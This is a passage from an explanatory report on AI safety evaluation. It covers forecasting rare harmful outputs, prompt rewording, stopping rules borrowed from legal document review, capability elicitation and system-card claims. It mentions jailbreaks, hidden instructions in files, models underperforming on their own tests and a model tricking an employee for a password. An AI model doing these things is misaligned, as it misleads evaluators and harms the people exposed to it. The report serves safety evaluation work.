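C and *k* are constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−8, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 10^−4. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, when *n* grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will be −2 at 10,000 queries and −1 at 100,000. A developer whose 1,000 test queries all got harmless answers could therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to get a harmful answer about one time in ten.

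To test this, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. For each one, they had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries designed to get harmful information. They then used small samples of the queries to forecast the highest probability in larger samples, and compared the forecasts with the true values. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. By comparison, applying the rule of three to 900 clean answers shows only that up to about 300 of the 90,000 might fail.

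The forecasts were less accurate over the full range of sample sizes, with 72 percent within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the highest ten, was too low 72 percent of the time.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling thousands of answers. A model can word the same information in many other ways, so that probability understates the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers and counted any that contained a key term. In 75 percent of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

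Angell and colleagues need fewer samples to estimate the chance that a model will give any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal signals to make it less safe, sample from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure a rate that low. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators usually can't use it on commercial models.

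All these forecasts assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool of 100,000 queries, which one AI model had written from one set of instructions. They also assumed that users don't adapt to the model's answers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that such forecasts will work on them, but it too simulates deployment by randomly splitting one set of tasks. Nobody has shown that the forecasts hold when people start asking different questions. They are also untested at the billions of queries of a real deployment, since the largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test.

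### A limit for one source of prompts

Rewording a request slightly can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to get around refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. An evaluator who sampled 100,000 answers to the original wording would probably have seen no harmful ones and put the upper limit on that chance at 3 in 100,000, which would be correct for the original wording but far too low for the worst rewording.

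How an evaluator samples answers matters too. In *Output Scouting*, Bell and Fonseca (2024) asked a Llama model 1,000 times whether it was all right to ignore a court summons, and it wrongly said yes 6 times. When they changed how the model chose its words to collect less likely answers, they found 19 and 28 such errors in the same number of attempts. The altered sampling is better for finding errors, but without reweighting, its counts don't show how often ordinary users would see them.

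*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) treats the probability of a rare failure as dependent on both the model and the source of prompts. The researchers' method generates prompts at random from a fixed source and looks for extremely long or repetitive answers, moving towards the worst cases in stages. If 10 percent of prompts pass a first threshold, 10 percent of those pass a second, and 10 percent of those pass a third, the probability of passing all three is 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but its estimates changed substantially when the researchers used a different source of prompts. They offer the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of what users will experience. They also point out that ordinary red teaming finds extreme failures but doesn't show how probable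 they are.

An evaluator who wants to apply a limit to other prompts has to assume something about how the two sources are related. Suppose no prompt is more than M times as likely to come from an attacker as from the test source. Then

attacker's success rate ≤ M × success rate in the test

If the test limit is 1 in 1,000 and M is 10, the attacker's success rate is at most 1 percent. If M is 1,000 or more, the limit rises to 100 percent. M is likely to be enormous for a real attacker, because someone who has found one working prompt can send it every time, even if the test source would produce it only once in a billion draws. If the test source could never produce that prompt, no value of M is large enough.

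Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real ones, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They might still resemble real attacks, but nobody can check, because there is no large public collection of them.

Suppose the developer in the invented campaign repairs all 81 failure modes that the four teams found. It then draws 3,000 prompts at random from a fixed source of chat messages, and the model answers all of them safely. The upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If users send a million such messages a day, as many as 1,000 failures a day would be consistent with this result.

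None of the 3,000 messages contains a file with hidden instructions, so the developer would have got the same result even if the repair for that kind of attack had failed completely. To test the repair, the developer would need new people with the fourth team's skills to attack the model again. If they found nothing, the strength of that evidence would depend on how often such a team succeeds against models known to have the weakness and against models without it.

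## When may evaluators stop searching and state a limit?

Evaluators eventually have to stop testing a model and say what it can't do. Lawyers and medical researchers make a similar decision when they review documents. A lawyer may have to hand over everything relevant to a lawsuit, and a researcher may want every study of a treatment, but both have to stop reading at some point.

Many of them use technology-assisted review. A program ranks the unread documents, people judge the ones at the top, and the program learns from their judgements and ranks the rest again. Much of what people read is relevant at first, but eventually almost none of it is, and they have to decide when to stop.

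In 2016, Cormack and Grossman proposed three rules for deciding when to stop searching in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*. They aim for a rule to achieve at least 70 percent recall in at least 95 percent of reviews.

### Ten random documents or a bend in the curve

The target method comes with a proof. It works as follows:

1. Reviewers read documents at random until they find ten relevant ones.
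2. They then run the search without telling the program, or anyone who guides it, which ten these are.
3. They stop when the search has found all ten.

The search stops before reaching 70 percent recall only if all ten are among the first 70 percent of the relevant documents it would find. The chance of that is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. Cormack and Grossman use a more cautious approximation, which gives just under 5 percent. The proof holds for any search method, because a poor one takes longer to find the ten.

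The random reading takes a lot of work when relevant documents are rare. If 1 percent of a collection is relevant, reviewers have to read about 1,000 documents to find ten relevant ones. For a typical request in the STAIRS study, they would have had to read 2,000 to 4,000. The usual practice in lawsuits is to estimate recall to within 5 percentage points, which takes much more reading because it requires about 385 randomly sampled relevant documents.

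The knee method requires no random sample. It looks for a bend in the curve that shows how many relevant documents reviewers have found against how many they have read. The bend is the point on the curve farthest from a straight line between its start and its current end. The rule then compares the rate of discovery before and after the bend:

slope ratio = (relevant before ÷ read before) ÷ ((relevant after + 1) ÷ read after)

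Suppose reviewers have found 190 relevant documents in the first 1,000 and only 10 in the next 2,000. Dividing the first rate by the second, with one added to the later count, gives 0.19 ÷ 0.0055, or about 35. These reviewers can stop, because the ratio only has to reach 6 once they have found 150 relevant documents. With fewer, the required ratio is 156 minus the number found, so a review with 50 finds needs a ratio of 106. In either case, reviewers must read at least 1,000 documents before stopping.

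The budget method requires a ratio of 6 and a minimum amount of reading, roughly what reviewers would have read for the target method's random sample. It also lets reviewers stop once they have read three quarters of the collection.

Cormack and Grossman tested the rules on 555 topics from eight test collections. The table gives results for five of them. Each cell shows the share of topics that reached 70 percent recall, then the average number of documents read.

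| Collection | Topics | Target method | Knee method | Budget method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2015 At Home | 30 | 100%; 44,079 | 93%; 5,244 | 97%; 43,896 |
| Reuters subjects | 103 | 96%; 83,412 | 99%; 60,645 | 99%; 70,601 |
| TREC 2002 Filtering | 50 | 98%; 133,788 | 100%; 3,857 | 100%; 143,798 |
| TREC 2004 Robust | 249 | 89%; 169,907 | 100%; 7,575 | 100%; 162,673 |
| TREC 2005 Robust | 50 | 100%; 155,405 | 100%; 8,444 | 100%; 134,719 |

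Over all 555 topics, the target method reached 70 percent recall about 94 percent of the time, slightly less often than its proof guarantees. The knee method has no proof, but it succeeded about 99 percent of the time, often with far less reading.

These figures count only the relevant documents that somebody had already found. The pool for AQUAINT, the TREC 2005 collection, missed many relevant articles that contained few of the topic's title words. If the review program also ranked such articles low, its true recall was lower than the table shows.

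### How uncertain is a recall estimate?

Reviewers who have stopped searching can check their recall by sampling the documents they left unread. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) shows how misleading a small sample can be. In its example, a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it leaves out, so its recall is 25 percent. An assessor reads 100 random documents from each group.

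Suppose half of the first sample is relevant, as expected. If the second sample contains 3 relevant documents, the estimated recall is 25 percent, which is correct. If it contains only 1, which has about a 15 percent chance of happening, the estimate is 50 percent. If it contains none, which has about a 5 percent chance, the estimate is 100 percent. Overestimates tend to be larger than underestimates, so the average estimate is 31 percent.

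If an assessor samples 100 of 100,000 unread documents and finds none that are relevant, the rule of three says, with 95 percent confidence, that up to 3 percent of the unread documents, or 3,000, could still be relevant. If the search had already found 1,000 relevant documents, its recall could be as low as 25 percent. Webber warns that evaluators who check their own work have an incentive to take small samples, because these are less likely to contain a relevant document they missed.

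The usual confidence interval for recall assumes that errors in either direction are equally likely, and it often fails to contain the true value. Webber recommends using the samples to calculate the probability of each possible number of relevant documents, both among the retrieved documents and among the rest. A computer then draws many pairs of numbers according to these probabilities and calculates recall for each pair. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the results. In Webber's tests, such intervals contained the true recall about as often as they should.

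With 50 relevant documents in the first sample and 3 in the second, this method puts recall between roughly 11 and 55 percent. A lawyer who needed 75 percent recall would know to keep searching, but an AI evaluator can't use the same check without a list of failure modes to sample from.

### Stopping when an estimate says so

Evaluators can estimate the total number of items without a full list of them. In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers could use such an estimate to decide when to stop. In their system, four learning programs of different types and a fifth member that picks at random take turns suggesting documents. The system counts how many of the five have suggested each relevant document, then applies Chao's formula to those counts to estimate how many relevant documents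 remain unseen.

In one run, the collection had 120 relevant documents. Reviewers read 500 documents and found 92 relevant ones, of which 40 each came from exactly one member and 33 from exactly two. The estimated total was 92 + 40² ÷ 66, or about 116, with a 95 percent range of 103 to 145. True recall was 77 percent, compared with 79 percent based on the point estimate and 63 percent based on the upper end of the range.

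Bron and colleagues ran the system 30 times on each of 94 datasets from literature reviews. One version stopped when the point estimate implied 95 percent recall, and a more cautious version stopped only when the upper end of the range did. They also tested older stopping rules, and those in the table all used a single program that ranks documents more efficiently.

| Stopping rule | Documents read | Average recall | Runs that reached 95% recall |
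|---|---|---|---|
| Chao's formula, point estimate | 23% | 84% | 10% |
| Chao's formula, upper end of range | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| Target method | 38% | 92% | 48% |
| Budget method | 35% | 97% | 76% |
| Stop after 200 irrelevant documents in a row | 41% | 98% | 89% |
| Knee method | 82% | 99% | 93% |
| Statistical test with random sampling | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The cautious version looks good on average, but it missed its target in 30 percent of runs. A reviewer gets only one run, so a good average offers little assurance. The cruder rule of stopping after 200 irrelevant documents in a row worked more often and required about the same amount of reading, though some of the improvement came from a better ranking program.

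The target method was designed for 70 percent recall, which it reached in 97 percent of runs. The knee method's results are less impressive than they look, because it met its stopping condition in only 34 percent of runs, and reviewers read every document in the rest. Bron and colleagues suspect this is because many of the datasets had fewer than 100 relevant documents.

The rule failed so often, despite using the upper end of a 95 percent range, partly because Chao's formula gives only a lower limit when some items are harder to find than others. The system also recalculated the estimate after every ten judgements and stopped the first time it was favourable, so an estimate that was too low by chance could end the review. Cormack and Grossman describe a similar bias when reviewers repeatedly check recall against a fixed sample.

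The four learning programs in Bron and colleagues' system all represent documents by the same word weights and learn from the same reviewers' judgements, so a relevant document with unusual wording could easily be hard for all four to find. This weakens their argument that the system's members search independently.

### Why a flat curve doesn't mean the list is complete

A discovery curve can flatten because nothing is left to find, or because the method ranks the remaining items very low or can't reach them at all. In document review, reviewers who doubt the ranking can read the rest of the collection, but a red team that keeps using the same methods may never find the failure modes it is missing.

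In the invented campaign, Teams A and B reported 70 findings, of which 58 were distinct. The third team reported 32, of which 2 were new. Leaving aside the minimum of 1,000 documents, the slope ratio is (58 ÷ 70) ÷ ((2 + 1) ÷ 32), or about 9. That would be high enough to stop if many items were known, but the rule requires 96 when only 60 are. If the third team had reported about 350 findings in total, with only 2 new, the ratio would have passed 96. The search would still have missed the 21 failure modes that the fourth team found with hidden instructions.

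A random target set would probably have prevented this mistake. Ten failure modes drawn at random from all 81 would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those 21, and the first three teams would not have found it. But evaluators can't draw such a sample before the full list exists, and planted failure modes aren't a random sample of the natural ones.

### Conditions for an upper limit on capability

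A developer who says that a model lacks a capability is claiming an upper limit on what the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the conditions under which tests can support such a claim. In the paper's argument, the developer chooses a measure of harm, tests the model on similar but safer tasks, elicits the best performance it can, and uses the result to estimate a limit on the harm.

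If the danger comes from people misusing the model, the red team has to be at least as capable as those people. Redwood Research gives the example of using 100 full-time contractors to represent terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have more skill, and both groups can read the same published research. No red team can represent everyone who works on AI, so its results are much weaker evidence of the limits of a model whose weights anyone can download.

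The limit also applies only while conditions stay the same. Better scaffolds and training methods can make an unchanged model more dangerous, so the developer has to repeat the tests as methods improve. Repeating them helps only if the developer can act on the results. It can restrict a model on its own secure servers but can't recall a stolen copy.

The developer must also show that its tests bring out what the model could do in use. Fine-tuning can fail at this because people can write only so many worked examples, and the model's best way of doing a task may differ from theirs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could have made them worse. Training on some tasks may also not fix underperformance on others. If a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and trains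 on five, the model might still underperform on one of the other five.

Redwood Research accepts imperfect elicitation if the developer leaves a safety margin between the highest score it can elicit and the level it considers dangerous. Experiments with deliberately weakened models, such as password-locked ones, can help show how large the margin should be. However, they can only show whether a method recovers performance the researchers already know about.

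If the model itself doesn't cooperate with the tests, any limit based on them is weaker.

### What the official protocols require

AISI's elicitation protocol is a checklist for getting the best performance out of a model. Researchers set a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a pilot study. They keep tuning data separate from test data, fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They share negative as well as positive results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. They also compare the effort they put in with the skills, knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker.

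The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives similar advice to outside evaluators. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union. It recommends dividing the test questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for early experiments
- 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
- 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which evaluators shouldn't look at while tuning

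An evaluator who tries many prompts on the same questions and reports the best score will tend to overstate the model's performance, because some of the gain is luck. That error is conservative for someone arguing that the model can't do a task. Testing on new questions is still useful, because it shows whether the prompts improved the model's performance more generally or only on the questions used for tuning.

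The network also wants evaluators to record every change they make, including settings they later discard, with the reason for each change and its effect. Readers can then see whether scores were still rising when the evaluators stopped.

As the network defines it, capability elicitation doesn't always have to aim for a model's upper limit. The right amount of elicitation depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it leaves open when a low score justifies saying that a model lacks a capability. It also leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money may skip.

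### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers who use tests to show that a model is safe should have to publish the assumptions behind their argument. For a model that already exists, they identify three:

- The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
- A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous one.
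- The evaluators have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

The assumption about the test task fails if there is another route to the same harm. For example, a model that can't write a working exploit might still get into a network by tricking an employee into giving it a password.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation when the danger is human misuse. It would help if evaluators had better access than attackers, for instance if they could fine-tune a version without safety training while the public could reach the model only through a monitored service. For harm that a model might cause on its own, there is no human attacker to match, so evaluators have to get close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify a claim to have done that.

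They want outside experts to review the assumptions, and regulators to halt development if a developer can't justify them. That rule would be severe, since they also believe many of the assumptions can't yet be justified. A requirement to publish the assumptions would be useful even without the halt. For example, a reader who knows evaluators tested only chat messages won't mistake the result for evidence about hidden instructions in files.

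### How developers word their claims

System cards, the documents developers publish about new models, tend to present claims about a model's limits as judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. But it "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The card adds, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty." Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, so it doesn't rely on this judgement alone.

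Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. For cybersecurity, where the model is more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's safeguards a wider safety margin, so they block some harmless requests. Anthropic states in the card that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", meaning an especially serious way around the safeguards. It is reporting the result of a search, not claiming that no such jailbreak exists.

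One test measured how well a version of the model trained to help with any request could run an influence campaign. Its score was in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people. These are fair reasons not to conclude that the model can manipulate real people on a large scale, but the test can't support a claim that it lacks the ability either.

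Other cards rely on comparisons with stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) argues that the model does not advance the frontier set by the company's more capable models. The July card for Claude Opus 5 similarly describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Such a comparison saves work and is reasonable if the stronger model was well tested. However, a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task, and if earlier tests underestimated the stronger model, the mistake carries over to the weaker one.

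OpenAI took a different approach in its card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes its capability results in general as a lower bound.

### Can tests support an upper limit at all?

On one view, tests of behaviour give only lower bounds, because somebody may always find a better way to elicit the capability. Kapoor and colleagues give reasons to doubt that an average benchmark score comes close to the upper limit, which depends on an agent's best performance with enough resources to get past incidental obstacles. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once when it forgot where it had stored some login details, and a fully automated test might have recorded a failure. They recommend reporting how success changes with money or the number of attempts, so that readers can see how much effort a result took.

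The opposing view is that developers have to make decisions, and that strong elicitation with a margin can support a limit for a particular threat and period. Redwood Research thinks companies can use simplified versions of the full argument for now, if they explain them clearly and have good reasons for them.

These views partly overlap. Redwood Research doesn't claim that a limit lasts forever or covers every attacker, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers may be able to justify adequate elicitation for misuse. The case for a limited claim is strongest when the attackers are people of known skill and the developer controls access to the model, and weakest for harm that a model might cause on its own.

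Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release if attackers could get it to complete 50 percent of a set of tasks. The developer's best method reaches 20 percent, and new techniques have recently added about 5 percentage points every three months. If that continues, attackers could reach 35 percent in nine months, which is 15 points below the threshold. The developer could then claim that the model will stay below 50 percent until a retest at that time.

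That margin is enough only if future gains are like past ones. The Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points, far more than a 15-point margin would cover. A developer therefore needs to retest early if somebody publishes a much better technique.

Suppose that, in the invented campaign, a new team with the fourth team's skills attacks the repaired model for a month without success. If that team has usually broken into models with known weaknesses, the developer could reasonably say that similar attackers with a month are unlikely to succeed against this version before the next test. The developer would have to withdraw the claim if it gave the model a new tool or released the weights. The claim also wouldn't cover attackers who try something the team never thought of.
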